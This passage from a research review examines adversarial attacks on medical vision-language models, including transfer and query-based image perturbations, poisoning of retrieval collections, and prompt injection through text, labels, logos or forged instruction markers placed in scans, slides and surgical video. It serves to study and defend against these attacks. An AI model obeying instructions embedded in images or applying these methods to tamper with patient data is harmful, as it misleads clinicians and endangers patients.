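Loughzali and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who takes them into account. They fine-tuned parts of their tokenizers on attacked images, then rebuilt each image from its codes before classifying it. AUC was between 0.858 and 0.996 against attacks prepared without the defence in mind, but fell to about zero for three of the four tokenizers when they computed a new attack through the defended system. They did not test any defence on LLaVA-Med.

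Pramana and colleagues did not adapt an attack to SafeMed-R1 in this way. They report results only for PGD attacks on images, although they describe two other attack methods. They say they did not test attacks on the text or the reasoning process, and they report no certified results.

It is also unclear how closely the training attack matched the test attack. According to the formulas, PGD changes the image, but according to the training details, it changed the input embeddings, the vectors that the model computes from its input. A limit on changes to those vectors isn't comparable with a limit on changes to pixels, and Pramana and colleagues give no limit for the test attack. The 84.45% may still reflect a real gain, but it is unknown how large an image change the model withstands.

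When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training directly to a standard LLaVA model, it performed worse on both unaltered and attacked images. The method worked only when they started with a vision encoder already adversarially trained on a very large set of images and captions. From that starting point, adversarial training of the whole model raised question-answering accuracy under attack by a further 4.3%.

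Pramana and colleagues report a gain more than ten times as large from a standard model, although they adjusted only 42.5 million added parameters in the first stage and 85 million in the second. Both results could be right, because Malik and colleagues used everyday photographs, while SafeMed-R1 answered multiple-choice questions from the collection it was trained on, which may be much easier to defend. A weak test attack would also explain the difference. Recomputing the attack on SafeMed-R1 with a stronger method would help decide between these explanations.

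Malik and colleagues also found a less demanding defence, which is to make strong random changes to the image just before an undefended model processes it. This raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker in that test had the model's parameters but didn't know about the random changes. An attacker who knows about them could look for an alteration that still works after most of them.

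Adversarial training can target misleading text as well as pixels. *Aloe-Vision* trained its models on 17,200 examples with false captions or hints, all built from one set of fracture X-rays, and tested the models on other kinds of medical image. For the smaller model, accuracy on classification questions with a false caption in the prompt rose from 15.0% to 43.8%, barely above the 41.67% expected from guessing. With the caption written into the image, accuracy rose from 2.3% to 13.7%.

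This training hardly changed accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. But when the prompt suggested a label, the training lowered the larger model's accuracy on classification questions from 75.0% to 63.5%.

The loss of clean accuracy in SafeMed-R1 may also be avoidable. In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) included attacked images or captions in a model's initial training data, then adapted the model to chest X-ray classification and to medical VQA on SLAKE. Attacking 5% or 10% of the image-caption pairs could improve results on unaltered test data from the same sources, but attacking larger shares worsened them. Their system picked answers from a fixed list, so the finding may not carry over to models that write their own answers.

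### From worst cases to real failures

A white-box attack that succeeds proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but one may also exist when the attack fails. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If the SafeMed-R1 figure comes from attacks computed on SafeMed-R1 itself, the model's worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 84.45% and could be far lower.

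The budget also matters, because a worst-case attack is less of a threat if anyone can see it. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) attacked medical image classifiers in *Secure yet fragile* and used a software measure of image similarity to judge whether the changes were visible. At a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, CT images and bowel tissue slides passed their threshold for an invisible change, but images of kidney cells did not. At 0.05, all three failed. The measure is only a stand-in for a clinician's eye, but the results suggest that changes made with the same budget can be hidden in one kind of image and visible in another.

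Loughzali and colleagues suggest that compression or transmission noise could produce the same errors without an attacker, but their control experiment suggests otherwise. Random changes at a budget of 8/255 left 98% of the easy answers right, while the iterative attack left 1% right. Real scanner faults and compression have more structure than random noise and can lower accuracy, but these experiments give no evidence that they often change an image in the rare directions that an attacker has to search for.

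The rate of harm from attacks depends first on how often attackers alter images. Suppose an attacker alters one image in 100,000 and three quarters of these attacks succeed. Per 100,000 images, attacks then cause less than one wrong answer on average, while a model with 95% clean accuracy makes about 5,000 ordinary errors. For a patient whose scan is attacked, however, the chance of a wrong answer is 75%.

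In a white-box experiment, the researcher feeds the altered image directly into the model and scores the answer as soon as it appears, which leaves out any steps that come before and after the model runs. The experiment also assumes that the attacker has the exact model under attack, which is realistic when a hospital runs an open model unchanged. If the hospital has fine-tuned its copy and kept the new parameters private, an attacker who has only the public version must rely on the attack transferring from that version to the hospital's.

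## Experiments in which the attacker cannot see inside the model

An attacker who lacks a model's parameters can't compute its gradient. They can instead use a transfer attack or estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different images. Some systems look up similar cases before they answer, so an attacker can mislead the search as well as the model.

### Why an image made for one model can mislead another

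The simplest explanation for why attacks transfer between models is that the models share a vision encoder. If two models use the same encoder, an altered image produces the same vectors in both, whichever language model receives them. Loughzali and colleagues needed only the encoder's parameters to make LLaVA-Med fail on easy questions. An attacker who knows which public encoder a private model uses therefore has much of what a white-box attack requires. If the developer has trained the encoder further, it differs from the public version, which may weaken the attack.

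Altered images also transfer between different encoders, probably because models that learn from similar data come to respond to similar patterns. In the weighted-sum model of the pneumothorax question, an attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the score by 2.36 and cut the probability of "yes" from 73% to 20%. If the attacker sends the same altered image to a second model whose weights have the same sizes but sometimes the opposite sign, the change raises the score wherever the signs differ, so the total drop is smaller.

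| Weights with the same sign in both models | Fall in the second model's score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.36 | 20% |
| 80% | 1.42 | 40% |
| 60% | 0.47 | 63% |
| 50% | 0 | 73% |

At 50% the changes cancel out, and the attack has no more effect than random noise. At 60% the attacker needs a budget of 20/255, five times as large, to get the full effect. Real networks are not linear, but the example suggests why a transfer attack may need a larger budget than a white-box attack. Attackers can also prepare an image on several models at once, which favours patterns that affect all of them over patterns that affect only one.

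### MedFocusLeak

In April 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published MedFocusLeak, a transfer attack that leaves the diseased area of an image unchanged. They tested it on 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, mammograms and pictures of skin. Software first marks the area of diagnostic interest. The attack then changes only squares of the surrounding background, by up to 16/255, so that four open encoders respond as if the image showed a false set of findings. It is also designed to shift the model's attention from the marked area to the background. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered MRI as completely normal.

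The attacker needs the original image, a way to replace it and some open models to prepare the attack on. They may not need to query the target model.

A version of GPT-4 compared each model's answer to the original image with its answer to the altered one, and rated from 0 to 1 how well the attack had changed the diagnosis. The six target models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Target model | MedFocusLeak | Best of five earlier attacks |
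|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

GPT-5's 0.48 is an average of the judge's scores, not the share of its diagnoses that were wrong. The judge was instructed to give 0.9 to 1 when a critical detail had changed plausibly, 0.4 to 0.6 when the change was minor or ambiguous, and 0.2 to 0.3 when the meaning had not changed. An average of about 0.48 could result from a third of the answers scoring 0.95 and the rest 0.25, or from every answer changing slightly. These outcomes would have very different consequences for patients. Ghosh and colleagues call the measure a score in some places and a success rate in others, and they give no threshold for success.

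One earlier attack's score of 0.07 on GPT-5 is also puzzling, because it is well below the score for having no effect. Under the scoring instructions, an answer gets such a low score when it describes the wrong kind of image or adds unrelated findings. Either the attack made GPT-5 do this, which would be a serious failure of another sort, or the judge did not follow the scale.

The judge is also not given the correct diagnosis. It scores how much an answer differs from the model's first answer, so an attack that corrects a mistake can receive a high score. The results lack a useful control, the judge's rating of two separate answers to the same unaltered image.

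In a smaller experiment with a clearer outcome, Ghosh and colleagues used 100 chest X-rays and counted an attack as successful if the model chose the wrong diagnostic category. MedFocusLeak succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLlama-Vision. But they don't report the model's error rate on the unaltered X-rays, so even this figure is hard to interpret.

The MedFocusLeak paper overstates its attack's gain on GPT-5. Its combined measure multiplies the judge's score by a measure of image similarity, and the paper claims that MedFocusLeak's 0.408 nearly doubles the strongest earlier result, 0.225. But its table lists an earlier attack, AttackVLM, at 0.33, so the improvement is about 24%. The paper also labels the ultrasound scores for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision "predicted" without explanation, so it is unclear whether anyone measured them.

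### Smaller budgets and reasoning models

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the attack with smaller budgets on three of the models.

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

At the two smaller budgets, MedVLM-R1's scores were no higher than the scoring instructions allow for an answer that has not meaningfully changed, and Gemini's were only slightly higher. The attack on these models therefore seems to depend on the largest budget. By contrast, the white-box attack on LLaVA-Med's encoder at 8/255 left only 1% of easy answers correct.

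Noise and similar defences also weakened the attack, lowering its score to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. Ghosh and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to defences because an earlier attack did worse, but 0.32 is barely above the range that indicates no effect.

Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that reasoning makes models inherently more resistant, because the attack scored low on MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering. The models differ in too many other ways for these scores to support that conclusion. When the researchers left out one of the four encoders used to prepare the attack, the score fell to 0.04 on Gemini and 0.03 on MedVLM-R1, but only to 0.32 on Qwen2.5-VL. The attack's success on the two reasoning models therefore depended heavily on the choice of encoders. These models' own encoders may have less in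 common with the ones the attacker used, so a better choice could raise the scores.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested transfer attacks on general rather than medical images. In some cases, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged the central part of an altered picture as uncertain and zoomed in to inspect it, but its final answer was still close to what the attacker wanted.

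### What "imperceptible" means here

The evidence that Ghosh and colleagues present is weaker than their claim that their changes are imperceptible and can deceive human experts. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the quality of 30 altered images of each type on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant indistinguishable from the original and 3 meant noticeably changed but still interpretable. Ghosh and colleagues report an average of 3.5 for MedFocusLeak, which is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable". Two earlier attacks scored 3.1 and 1.5, so MedFocusLeak is less conspicuous than either.

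The other evidence is an average similarity of 0.85 between the original and altered images, computed with Med-CLIP, a medical vision encoder. This similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two images' vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A value of 0.85 has no established link to what a person can see.

The interns rated quality relative to the original image. A doctor at work has no original to compare with and might miss a change that the interns noticed, although an experienced radiologist might also see more than an intern. At the same budget of 16/255, participants in *Pushing the Frontier* judged about 30% of altered images to be altered. Those were general images, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that such changes tend to stand out more on grey medical scans.

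Limiting the changes to the background preserves the main finding only to the extent that the software locates it accurately. If the software marks a lung mass and treats the rest of the X-ray as background, the attack may alter the edge of the lung, where a small pneumothorax would appear. The method also has less background to alter in pathology slides, where diagnostic tissue can fill most of the image.

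### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need another model. Suppose they make a small change to an X-ray and the probability of "yes" rises from 73.0% to 73.1%, while the opposite change lowers it to 72.9%. The two answers reveal the slope in that direction:

slope along u ≈ [s(x + hu) − s(x − hu)] / 2h

Here x is the image, u is the direction of the change, h is its size and s is the score the model returns. These attacks are called zero-order because they use a function's values but not its derivatives.

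The method is slow if the attacker tests every value separately. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating one complete gradient would take 301,056 queries, at two queries per value. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by testing only broad, smooth patterns of light and dark. If 1,000 such patterns were enough, one estimate would take 2,000 queries. However, this narrower search can miss harmful changes that depend on fine detail.

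In 2026, *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* applied this idea to MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. It used multiple-choice questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical benchmark, with images that included radiology scans, pathology images and heart traces. When a model had first answered a question correctly, more than 40% of the attacks changed its answer.

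The attacker in this study cannot see the model's parameters but can see its scores for each possible next token. With these scores, the attacker can detect the effect of a change even when the written answer stays the same, such as when "yes" falls from 73.0% to 72.9%. Someone who sees only the word "yes" learns nothing from such a change and has to find one large enough to alter the word.

Two features of the test affect how far the result applies to routine use. On hard questions, a model sometimes picks the right option with little confidence, and small changes can easily reverse such answers. The attacks also worked better when they could alter colours than when they could alter only brightness. X-rays and CT scans are grey, so the weaker, brightness-only attacks are more relevant to most radiology.

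### One altered image, any question

Someone who tampers with an image in an archive may not know what a doctor will later ask about it. An attack tuned to "Is there a pneumothorax?" might fail when the question is "What is abnormal about the lung?" Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, tried to remove this dependence on wording. Their method runs two opposing searches. One adjusts a piece of text to help the model answer correctly, and the other adjusts the image to make the model fail despite that help. An image change that still causes failure under these conditions should work with many questions.

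Across three medical models from 2025 or earlier and four medical VQA datasets, SPARTA succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a baseline attack. The small gap suggests that the baseline already carried over to new questions quite well. Attacks that greatly change the vision encoder's output should carry over, because the encoder usually processes the image without using the question.

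The transfer here is between questions rather than between models. The two searches would normally require the gradients of at least one model. SPARTA is therefore best read as showing what an attacker can do without knowing the question, and it gives little evidence about an attacker who also lacks access to the model.

### Systems that retrieve reference cases

Some medical systems search a collection of reports, images or guidelines before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An encoder turns the patient's image into a vector e and compares it with a stored vector k for each document, usually by their cosine:

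cos(e, k) = (e · k) / (|e| |k|)

The system gives the language model the question and the documents with the highest values. Good documents can correct the model's mistakes, but misleading ones can override a correct reading of the image.

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks the search for reports by altering the patient's image. Suppose an X-ray has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with a report of pneumothorax and 0.78 with a report of clear lungs. A slight shift in the X-ray's vector can reverse that order, so that the system wrongly retrieves the report of clear lungs. Medusa moves the vector towards reports that support the attacker's diagnosis and away from correct ones. The attacker prepares the change on several substitute encoders.

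The attacker in Medusa knows generally how such systems work and may know that the target searches with a medical variant of CLIP, a widely used family of encoders. The attacker doesn't have its parameters and can't change the system's standing instructions or documents. Shang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud as a motive, since a patient could use a false result as evidence of misdiagnosis.

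Experiments with the Medusa attack covered reports of pneumonia and diagnoses of oedema (excess fluid), using three search encoders and two language models from 2023, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B. The average success rate exceeded 90% with suitable settings, and the attack remained effective against four defences, including random resizing. But an attacker who can't measure success on the target may not know which settings are suitable.

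The paper also leaves unclear how much the language model could have resisted the attack, because one formula gives it only the question and the retrieved documents, while another also includes the image. If the model never receives the image, the documents are its only evidence about the patient, and an attack that controls the search largely controls the answer. A model that receives both could detect a contradiction between them, but might still follow the documents if its visual grounding is weak.

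### False entries in the reference collection

An attacker can also tamper with the collection itself. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their version of this attack MedThreatRAG. They assume that a hospital regularly accepts new image-report pairs from users or automated feeds, and that an attacker without access to the model can submit false ones. Some false pairs have reports that reverse a finding, some have synthetic X-rays, and others combine an image with a report that contradicts it.

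The formulas for the contradictory pairs use gradients from the encoders and the language model. An attacker without access to the target would have to get these gradients from substitute models, so this part of the attack requires more than permission to submit documents.

Zuo and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med 1.5 and Qwen-VL, which date from 2023 and 2024, on questions about chest X-rays from two collections. The table gives F1, which is high only when a model finds most of what is present and raises few false alarms. "Mixed" means the attack used both false text and false images.

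| Condition | LLaVA-Med 1.5, IU X-ray | LLaVA-Med 1.5, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Clean retrieval | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| Mixed, 15% | 59.26 | 80.99 | 65.24 | 78.25 |
| Mixed, 35% | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

The abstract reports that the attack reduces F1 by up to 27.66%, but this figure is in percentage points (a fall from 79.02 to 51.36), and the relative loss is 35%. Much of the fall cancels the gain that retrieval had provided. On IU X-ray, LLaVA-Med scored 6.64 points lower under attack than it did without retrieval. With 15% poisoning, three of the four combinations still did better than with no retrieval, but with 35% only one did. A hospital could therefore limit the harm by switching retrieval off, but only if it suspected tampering.

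False text lowered performance more than false images did. At the 35% level on IU X-ray, LLaVA-Med's F1 fell to 53.73 with false text alone, close to the result for the mixed attack, and to 67.17 with false images alone. An attacker may therefore get most of the effect by writing false reports, without making synthetic X-rays.

The paper also concludes that a single false entry can steer answers, which goes beyond what these tests show. The percentages appear to describe the share of false material, and 35% would be a lot to slip into a large, well-kept collection. But the overall share may be a poor measure of the danger, because a system retrieves only a few documents for each question. If it retrieves five reports and an attacker plants five that closely match one rare condition, the planted reports could be the only ones it uses for a question about that condition, even in a collection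 of a million. The attacker would have to predict which cases people will ask about, or make the entries resemble many of them. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on such collections produced plausible but incorrect answers in tests with five language models.

### What a hospital or a public chatbot would expose

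An attacker has little reason to use a black-box method against a hospital that runs an open model unchanged. If the model has been privately fine-tuned, the public version is probably a better starting point for a transfer attack than the general encoders that Ghosh and colleagues used. In either case, the attacker must change the image before it reaches the model. An outsider would first need access to the hospital's systems, which some employees and suppliers already have.

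The query attack is harder to carry out in a hospital. A doctor's screen usually shows a written answer without next-token scores, and thousands of requests about nearly identical X-rays should stand out to anyone reading the log. But a hospital or supplier that offers the model through a programming interface might expose the scores without a clinical reason. The query-based study recommends monitoring these signals, because keeping the parameters private did not prevent its attacks.

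Anyone can upload an altered image to a public chatbot without breaking into a system. But the person who uploads the image is usually the one who reads the answer, so many attacks would deceive only the attacker. Exceptions include a patient who wants to mislead an insurer and someone who gives another person an altered image to upload.

An attacker can also try many altered images on the chatbot and keep only those that work. If one altered image in ten worked and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success. An insurance fraudster needs only one convincing answer and could find it using the chatbot's written answers alone. Someone who targets a particular patient has less freedom, because the image must still pass as that patient's. The provider can replace the model without notice, so an image that worked last month may fail today.

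The risk of poisoning depends on who can add to the material a system searches. A hospital that admits only reviewed guidelines gives attackers few opportunities, while one that automatically adds each day's reports gives them more, especially if the attacker is an insider who writes those reports. A chatbot that searches the web may retrieve pages that anyone can publish, but a false page can affect the answer only if it ranks highly for the patient's question.

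## Experiments with written instructions hidden in images and prompts

Prompt injection requires only text that the model can read, not gradients or repeated queries. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that on large general models, text placed in images has advantages over gradient-based attacks and takes little computing power.

### Why a model may obey a picture

A language model receives the image's vectors in the same sequence as the doctor's question and the developer's standing instructions. If an X-ray has a sentence in its margin, the image's vectors can carry that sentence's meaning into the sequence. The model learns in training to follow instructions, but it cannot reliably tell which words come from someone entitled to give them. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) states that language models have no formal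 way to distinguish instructions from data.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, added faint text with a false diagnosis to photographs of skin lesions and measured whether the encoder's vector for each image moved towards the meaning of that text. Their score subtracts the average match with unrelated phrases of similar length, so zero means the meaning had no effect. BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder, scored 0.37 and the general encoder CLIP scored 0.27. Blurring and compressing the image moved BiomedCLIP's vector almost as far as the false diagnosis did but scored only 0.02. Text of the same size in the same place, but with no diagnostic content, scored 0.04, so the encoder was responding to what the words meant. The effect disappeared when resizing made the letters too small for the encoder to read.

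Hauke and colleagues tried to make Gemma-3-27B, a general model from 2025, recommend a particular blood pressure drug, using either an ordinary written instruction or forged versions of the special markers that separate the developer's instructions from everything else. In typed documents, the forged markers worked in all 50 cases and the ordinary instruction in 35. In images, the forged markers worked in 9 of 19 cases and the ordinary instruction in 18, probably because typed markers enter the model's input as real markers, while an image contains only a picture of them.

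Many experiments described as prompt injection don't instruct the model to do anything, such as call an organ healthy. Instead, they present a false claim, such as a label with the wrong diagnosis. The claim can mislead a model that relies more on text than on the image. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) found that models given both images and clinical reports often overlook important visual evidence in favour of the text.

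### The oncology study

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues carried out the first quantitative test of prompt injection in medicine (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025). They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of melanoma. They asked four models from 2024 to describe each image and fill in a template. Each of the 594 attacks included an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. The instruction was in the user's text, on a blank area beside the medical image, or in another image sent just before it.

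A licensed physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion. The last column of the table is calculated from the two miss rates.

| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Net share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define attack success rate as the rise in the miss rate, which was 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Both models lost about six in seven of their detections, and Reka Core's rate is lower only because it detected fewer lesions without the attack.

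None of the models read these images reliably, even without an attack. Their miss rates are alarming because the researchers had chosen lesions that looked highly suspicious. The models also named the right organ only 59% to 80% of the time.

Faint or tiny writing harmed GPT-4o's and Reka Core's performance about as much as large, clear writing. Low contrast reduced the Claude models' miss rates under attack, from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 and from 69% to 14% for Claude 3. The 14% is below Claude 3's miss rate with no attack, which shows how noisy the results are. The 594 attacks are variations on the same 18 images, so they provide much less information about how results would vary between patients than 594 separate cases would. Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint and tiny text as not obvious to human observers but do not report testing this.

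The attacks worked on every type of image for which the study gives an average success rate, from 32% on ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% on tissue slides. Only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant. An instruction in the preceding image did less harm than one in the question or in the image itself.

Like the Kyushu study, this one included only cancers, so it couldn't test for false alarms. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested for them in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, using ten models and 600 brain MRI studies. Without an attack, the median model found 79% of the tumours and correctly cleared 59% of the tumour-free scans. When the image contained a visible false radiology report, all ten models reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan. With text that human reviewers couldn't see, the median false alarm rate was 84%,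 about twice the rate without an attack.

### Defences that read the same image

Clusmann and colleagues tried adding a reminder to the prompt that the model should meet the highest ethical standards. They also had a second copy of the model act as a supervisor, which looked for malicious content in the image and could replace the first answer. These measures didn't help Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core, either separately or together.

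The ethics reminder did help Claude 3.5, cutting attack success from 64.8% to 27.8%, or from 35 to 15 of 54 attempts. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the model reported no disease, so the 15 include lesions it would have missed anyway, about nine at its ordinary miss rate of 17%. The reminder may therefore have removed most of the attack's effect on this model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training explains the difference, but note that developers haven't published enough about their training to test such explanations.

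Akbasli and colleagues had limited success with a defensive prompt of their own. Against text that people couldn't see, it lowered the median attack success rate from 57% to 44%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan.

A supervisor may fail because it receives the same altered image as the system it supervises. Paul and colleagues studied a system with two parts that could in principle check each other. A search tool finds similar photographs of skin lesions and takes their majority diagnosis. A vision-language model, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-Med 1.5, then uses the image and the tool's results to classify the lesion as cancer or not. The researchers placed faint false text on the lesion in 344 test photographs.

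When the tool cropped each photograph to the lesion before searching, both parts were wrong in 55% of cases. When it searched with the whole photograph, resizing shrank the text until the tool could barely read it, and both parts were wrong in 35% of cases. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always agree, so a safety check that looks only for disagreement would miss 71% of the cases with an error in the cropping version and 43% in the whole-photograph version. Tests on unaltered photographs would not reveal this difference, because the two versions were almost equally accurate on them.

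The model and the tool were both wrong partly because the model relied on the tool. In the cropping version, removing the search results reduced the share of cases in which both were wrong from 55% to 38%. The remaining overlap is consistent with the same text misleading each of them separately. When the text was in the margin, cropping happened to remove it before the search, and both were wrong in at most 9% of cases.

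### Writing that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found pen marks on 18.1% of slides from five German institutions, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

They then asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to judge tumour stage, lymph node involvement or the type of mutation from slides with a correct label, a false label or no label. On unlabelled slides, the average scores for the three tasks ranged from 31% to 64%. With correct labels, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%, while with false labels all three scored 0%, so the models were evidently copying the label.

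The researchers invented a prostate cancer centre and an ovarian cancer centre, put their logos on slides of both cancers and asked the models which organ the tissue came from. Accuracy was between 0% and 9% with the wrong logo, compared with 18% to 43% without a logo. Relying on a logo is harder to defend than trusting a pathologist's note, which is often sensible because most such notes are right. Telling the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks made no significant difference when the label was misleading.

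A filter that searches images for commands would miss all of this, because a logo or a tumour stage is not a command. Removing all writing would be safer, but it would also remove correct notes and markings that a reader may need, such as left and right markers.

### Surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 video clips from keyhole operations and colonoscopies, most of them 30 seconds long. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding, polyps and objects left in the abdomen, and rating the surgeon's skill. In February 2026, the researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) and three models from 2025.

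The text attack added a false statement to the question. The visual attack placed a false result in a corner of the image, styled to look like the display of another monitoring system. Both attacks used false claims rather than instructions. The table gives accuracy averaged over all tasks.

| Model | No attack | False text in question | Overlay, first frame | Overlay, last frame | Overlay, first half | Overlay, whole clip |
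|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Most of the tasks were yes/no questions, so scores near 0.2, far below chance, mean that the models were mostly repeating the false claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and sometimes warned that the overlay didn't match the video.

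Longer overlays did more harm, but even one frame had a large effect on some models. A 30-second clip has about 750 frames, and marking only the last one lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.39. Video models often process only a sample of the frames, so one marked frame can be a large part of what they receive. Some questions were also about what was visible at the end of the clip, and GPT-o4-mini-high was especially sensitive to a marked last frame when detecting foreign objects.

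A more focused test on bleeding used ten clips with bleeding and ten without, each run three times. The overlay stayed on screen throughout and was always wrong about whether the clip showed bleeding.

| Model | Bleeding clips, no attack | Bleeding clips, attacked | Clips without bleeding, no attack | Clips without bleeding, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
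| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |

False text could thus both hide real bleeding and cause false alarms. In the main test, all the clips used to test bleeding detection showed bleeding and all the images used to test polyp detection showed a polyp, so a model that tended to say "yes" would look better than it was. Qwen2.5-VL found all the bleeding but also reported it in 30% of clips that had none.

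Zhang and colleagues then tried less conspicuous text on the bleeding clips. When they styled the text as ordinary equipment information, GPT-o4-mini-high again scored 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93%. They conclude that covert text caused clinically relevant declines in all four models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only two wrong answers in 30, which is weak evidence of a decline.

The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step and gave them worked examples. Under the standard overlay, this raised accuracy on the bleeding clips from 42% to 67% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 57% to 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 77%, and GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 50% to 37%. These differences are based on ten clips. GPT-o4-mini-high also did slightly worse with step-by-step reasoning when there was no attack (73% instead of 80%), so part of its drop may be unrelated to the overlay.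 The worked examples, rather than the reasoning, may have helped the models that improved.

### Models from 2026

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested the newest models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, through their public websites in April 2026. They used 52 close-up images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half benign moles, all confirmed by tissue examination. To attack the models, they added a single word giving the opposite of the true diagnosis. They put it in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the image) or in both.

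Without the word, accuracy was 62.2% for Claude, 59.0% for Gemini and 58.3% for GPT-5.4. With it, no model scored above 1.9% in any version of the attack. In the Kyushu study's small test of 2025 models, prompt injection succeeded 38% to 69% of the time, so these results show no sign that the problem is solved in newer models.

This test was unusually easy for an attacker, so it doesn't show that newer models are more vulnerable. The models scored little better than guessing, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas without any attack. A model that can barely tell the two kinds of lesion apart has little visual evidence to outweigh the attacker's word. The models also had to answer "benign" or "malignant", with no option to report a conflict. Güler and colleagues call the result an upper limit for single-word manipulation because the attacker knew every correct diagnosis.

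A word that appears only in an image's metadata can change the answer only if the website passes it to the model in some form, and Güler and colleagues did not establish whether or how each website does this. The test is worth repeating with full control over what the model receives. If the result holds, inspecting the picture would not be enough to find the attack.

A patient who repeated the question to be sure would not discover the manipulation either, because the models would nearly always give the same wrong answer. On unaltered images, the models changed their diagnosis at least once in three attempts for 15% to 25% of lesions. With the false word, they did so for 0% to 1.9%, and their stated confidence did not fall on average.

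### Does the model see wrongly or only answer wrongly?

Zhang and colleagues argue that injected text corrupts a model's perception and doesn't just override its final answer. They base this on the step-by-step test, in which the models assessed the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. Under attack, the models also made errors in these assessments. GPT-o4-mini-high described the flow correctly in only 37% of answers and the quantity in 33%.

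The inference assumes that the written steps show how the model reached its verdict. Although the steps come first in the text, the model has already processed the overlay before it starts writing, so it can describe the blood in a way that fits the verdict it will give. According to Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, such models' explanations often sound plausible without reflecting the actual decision process.

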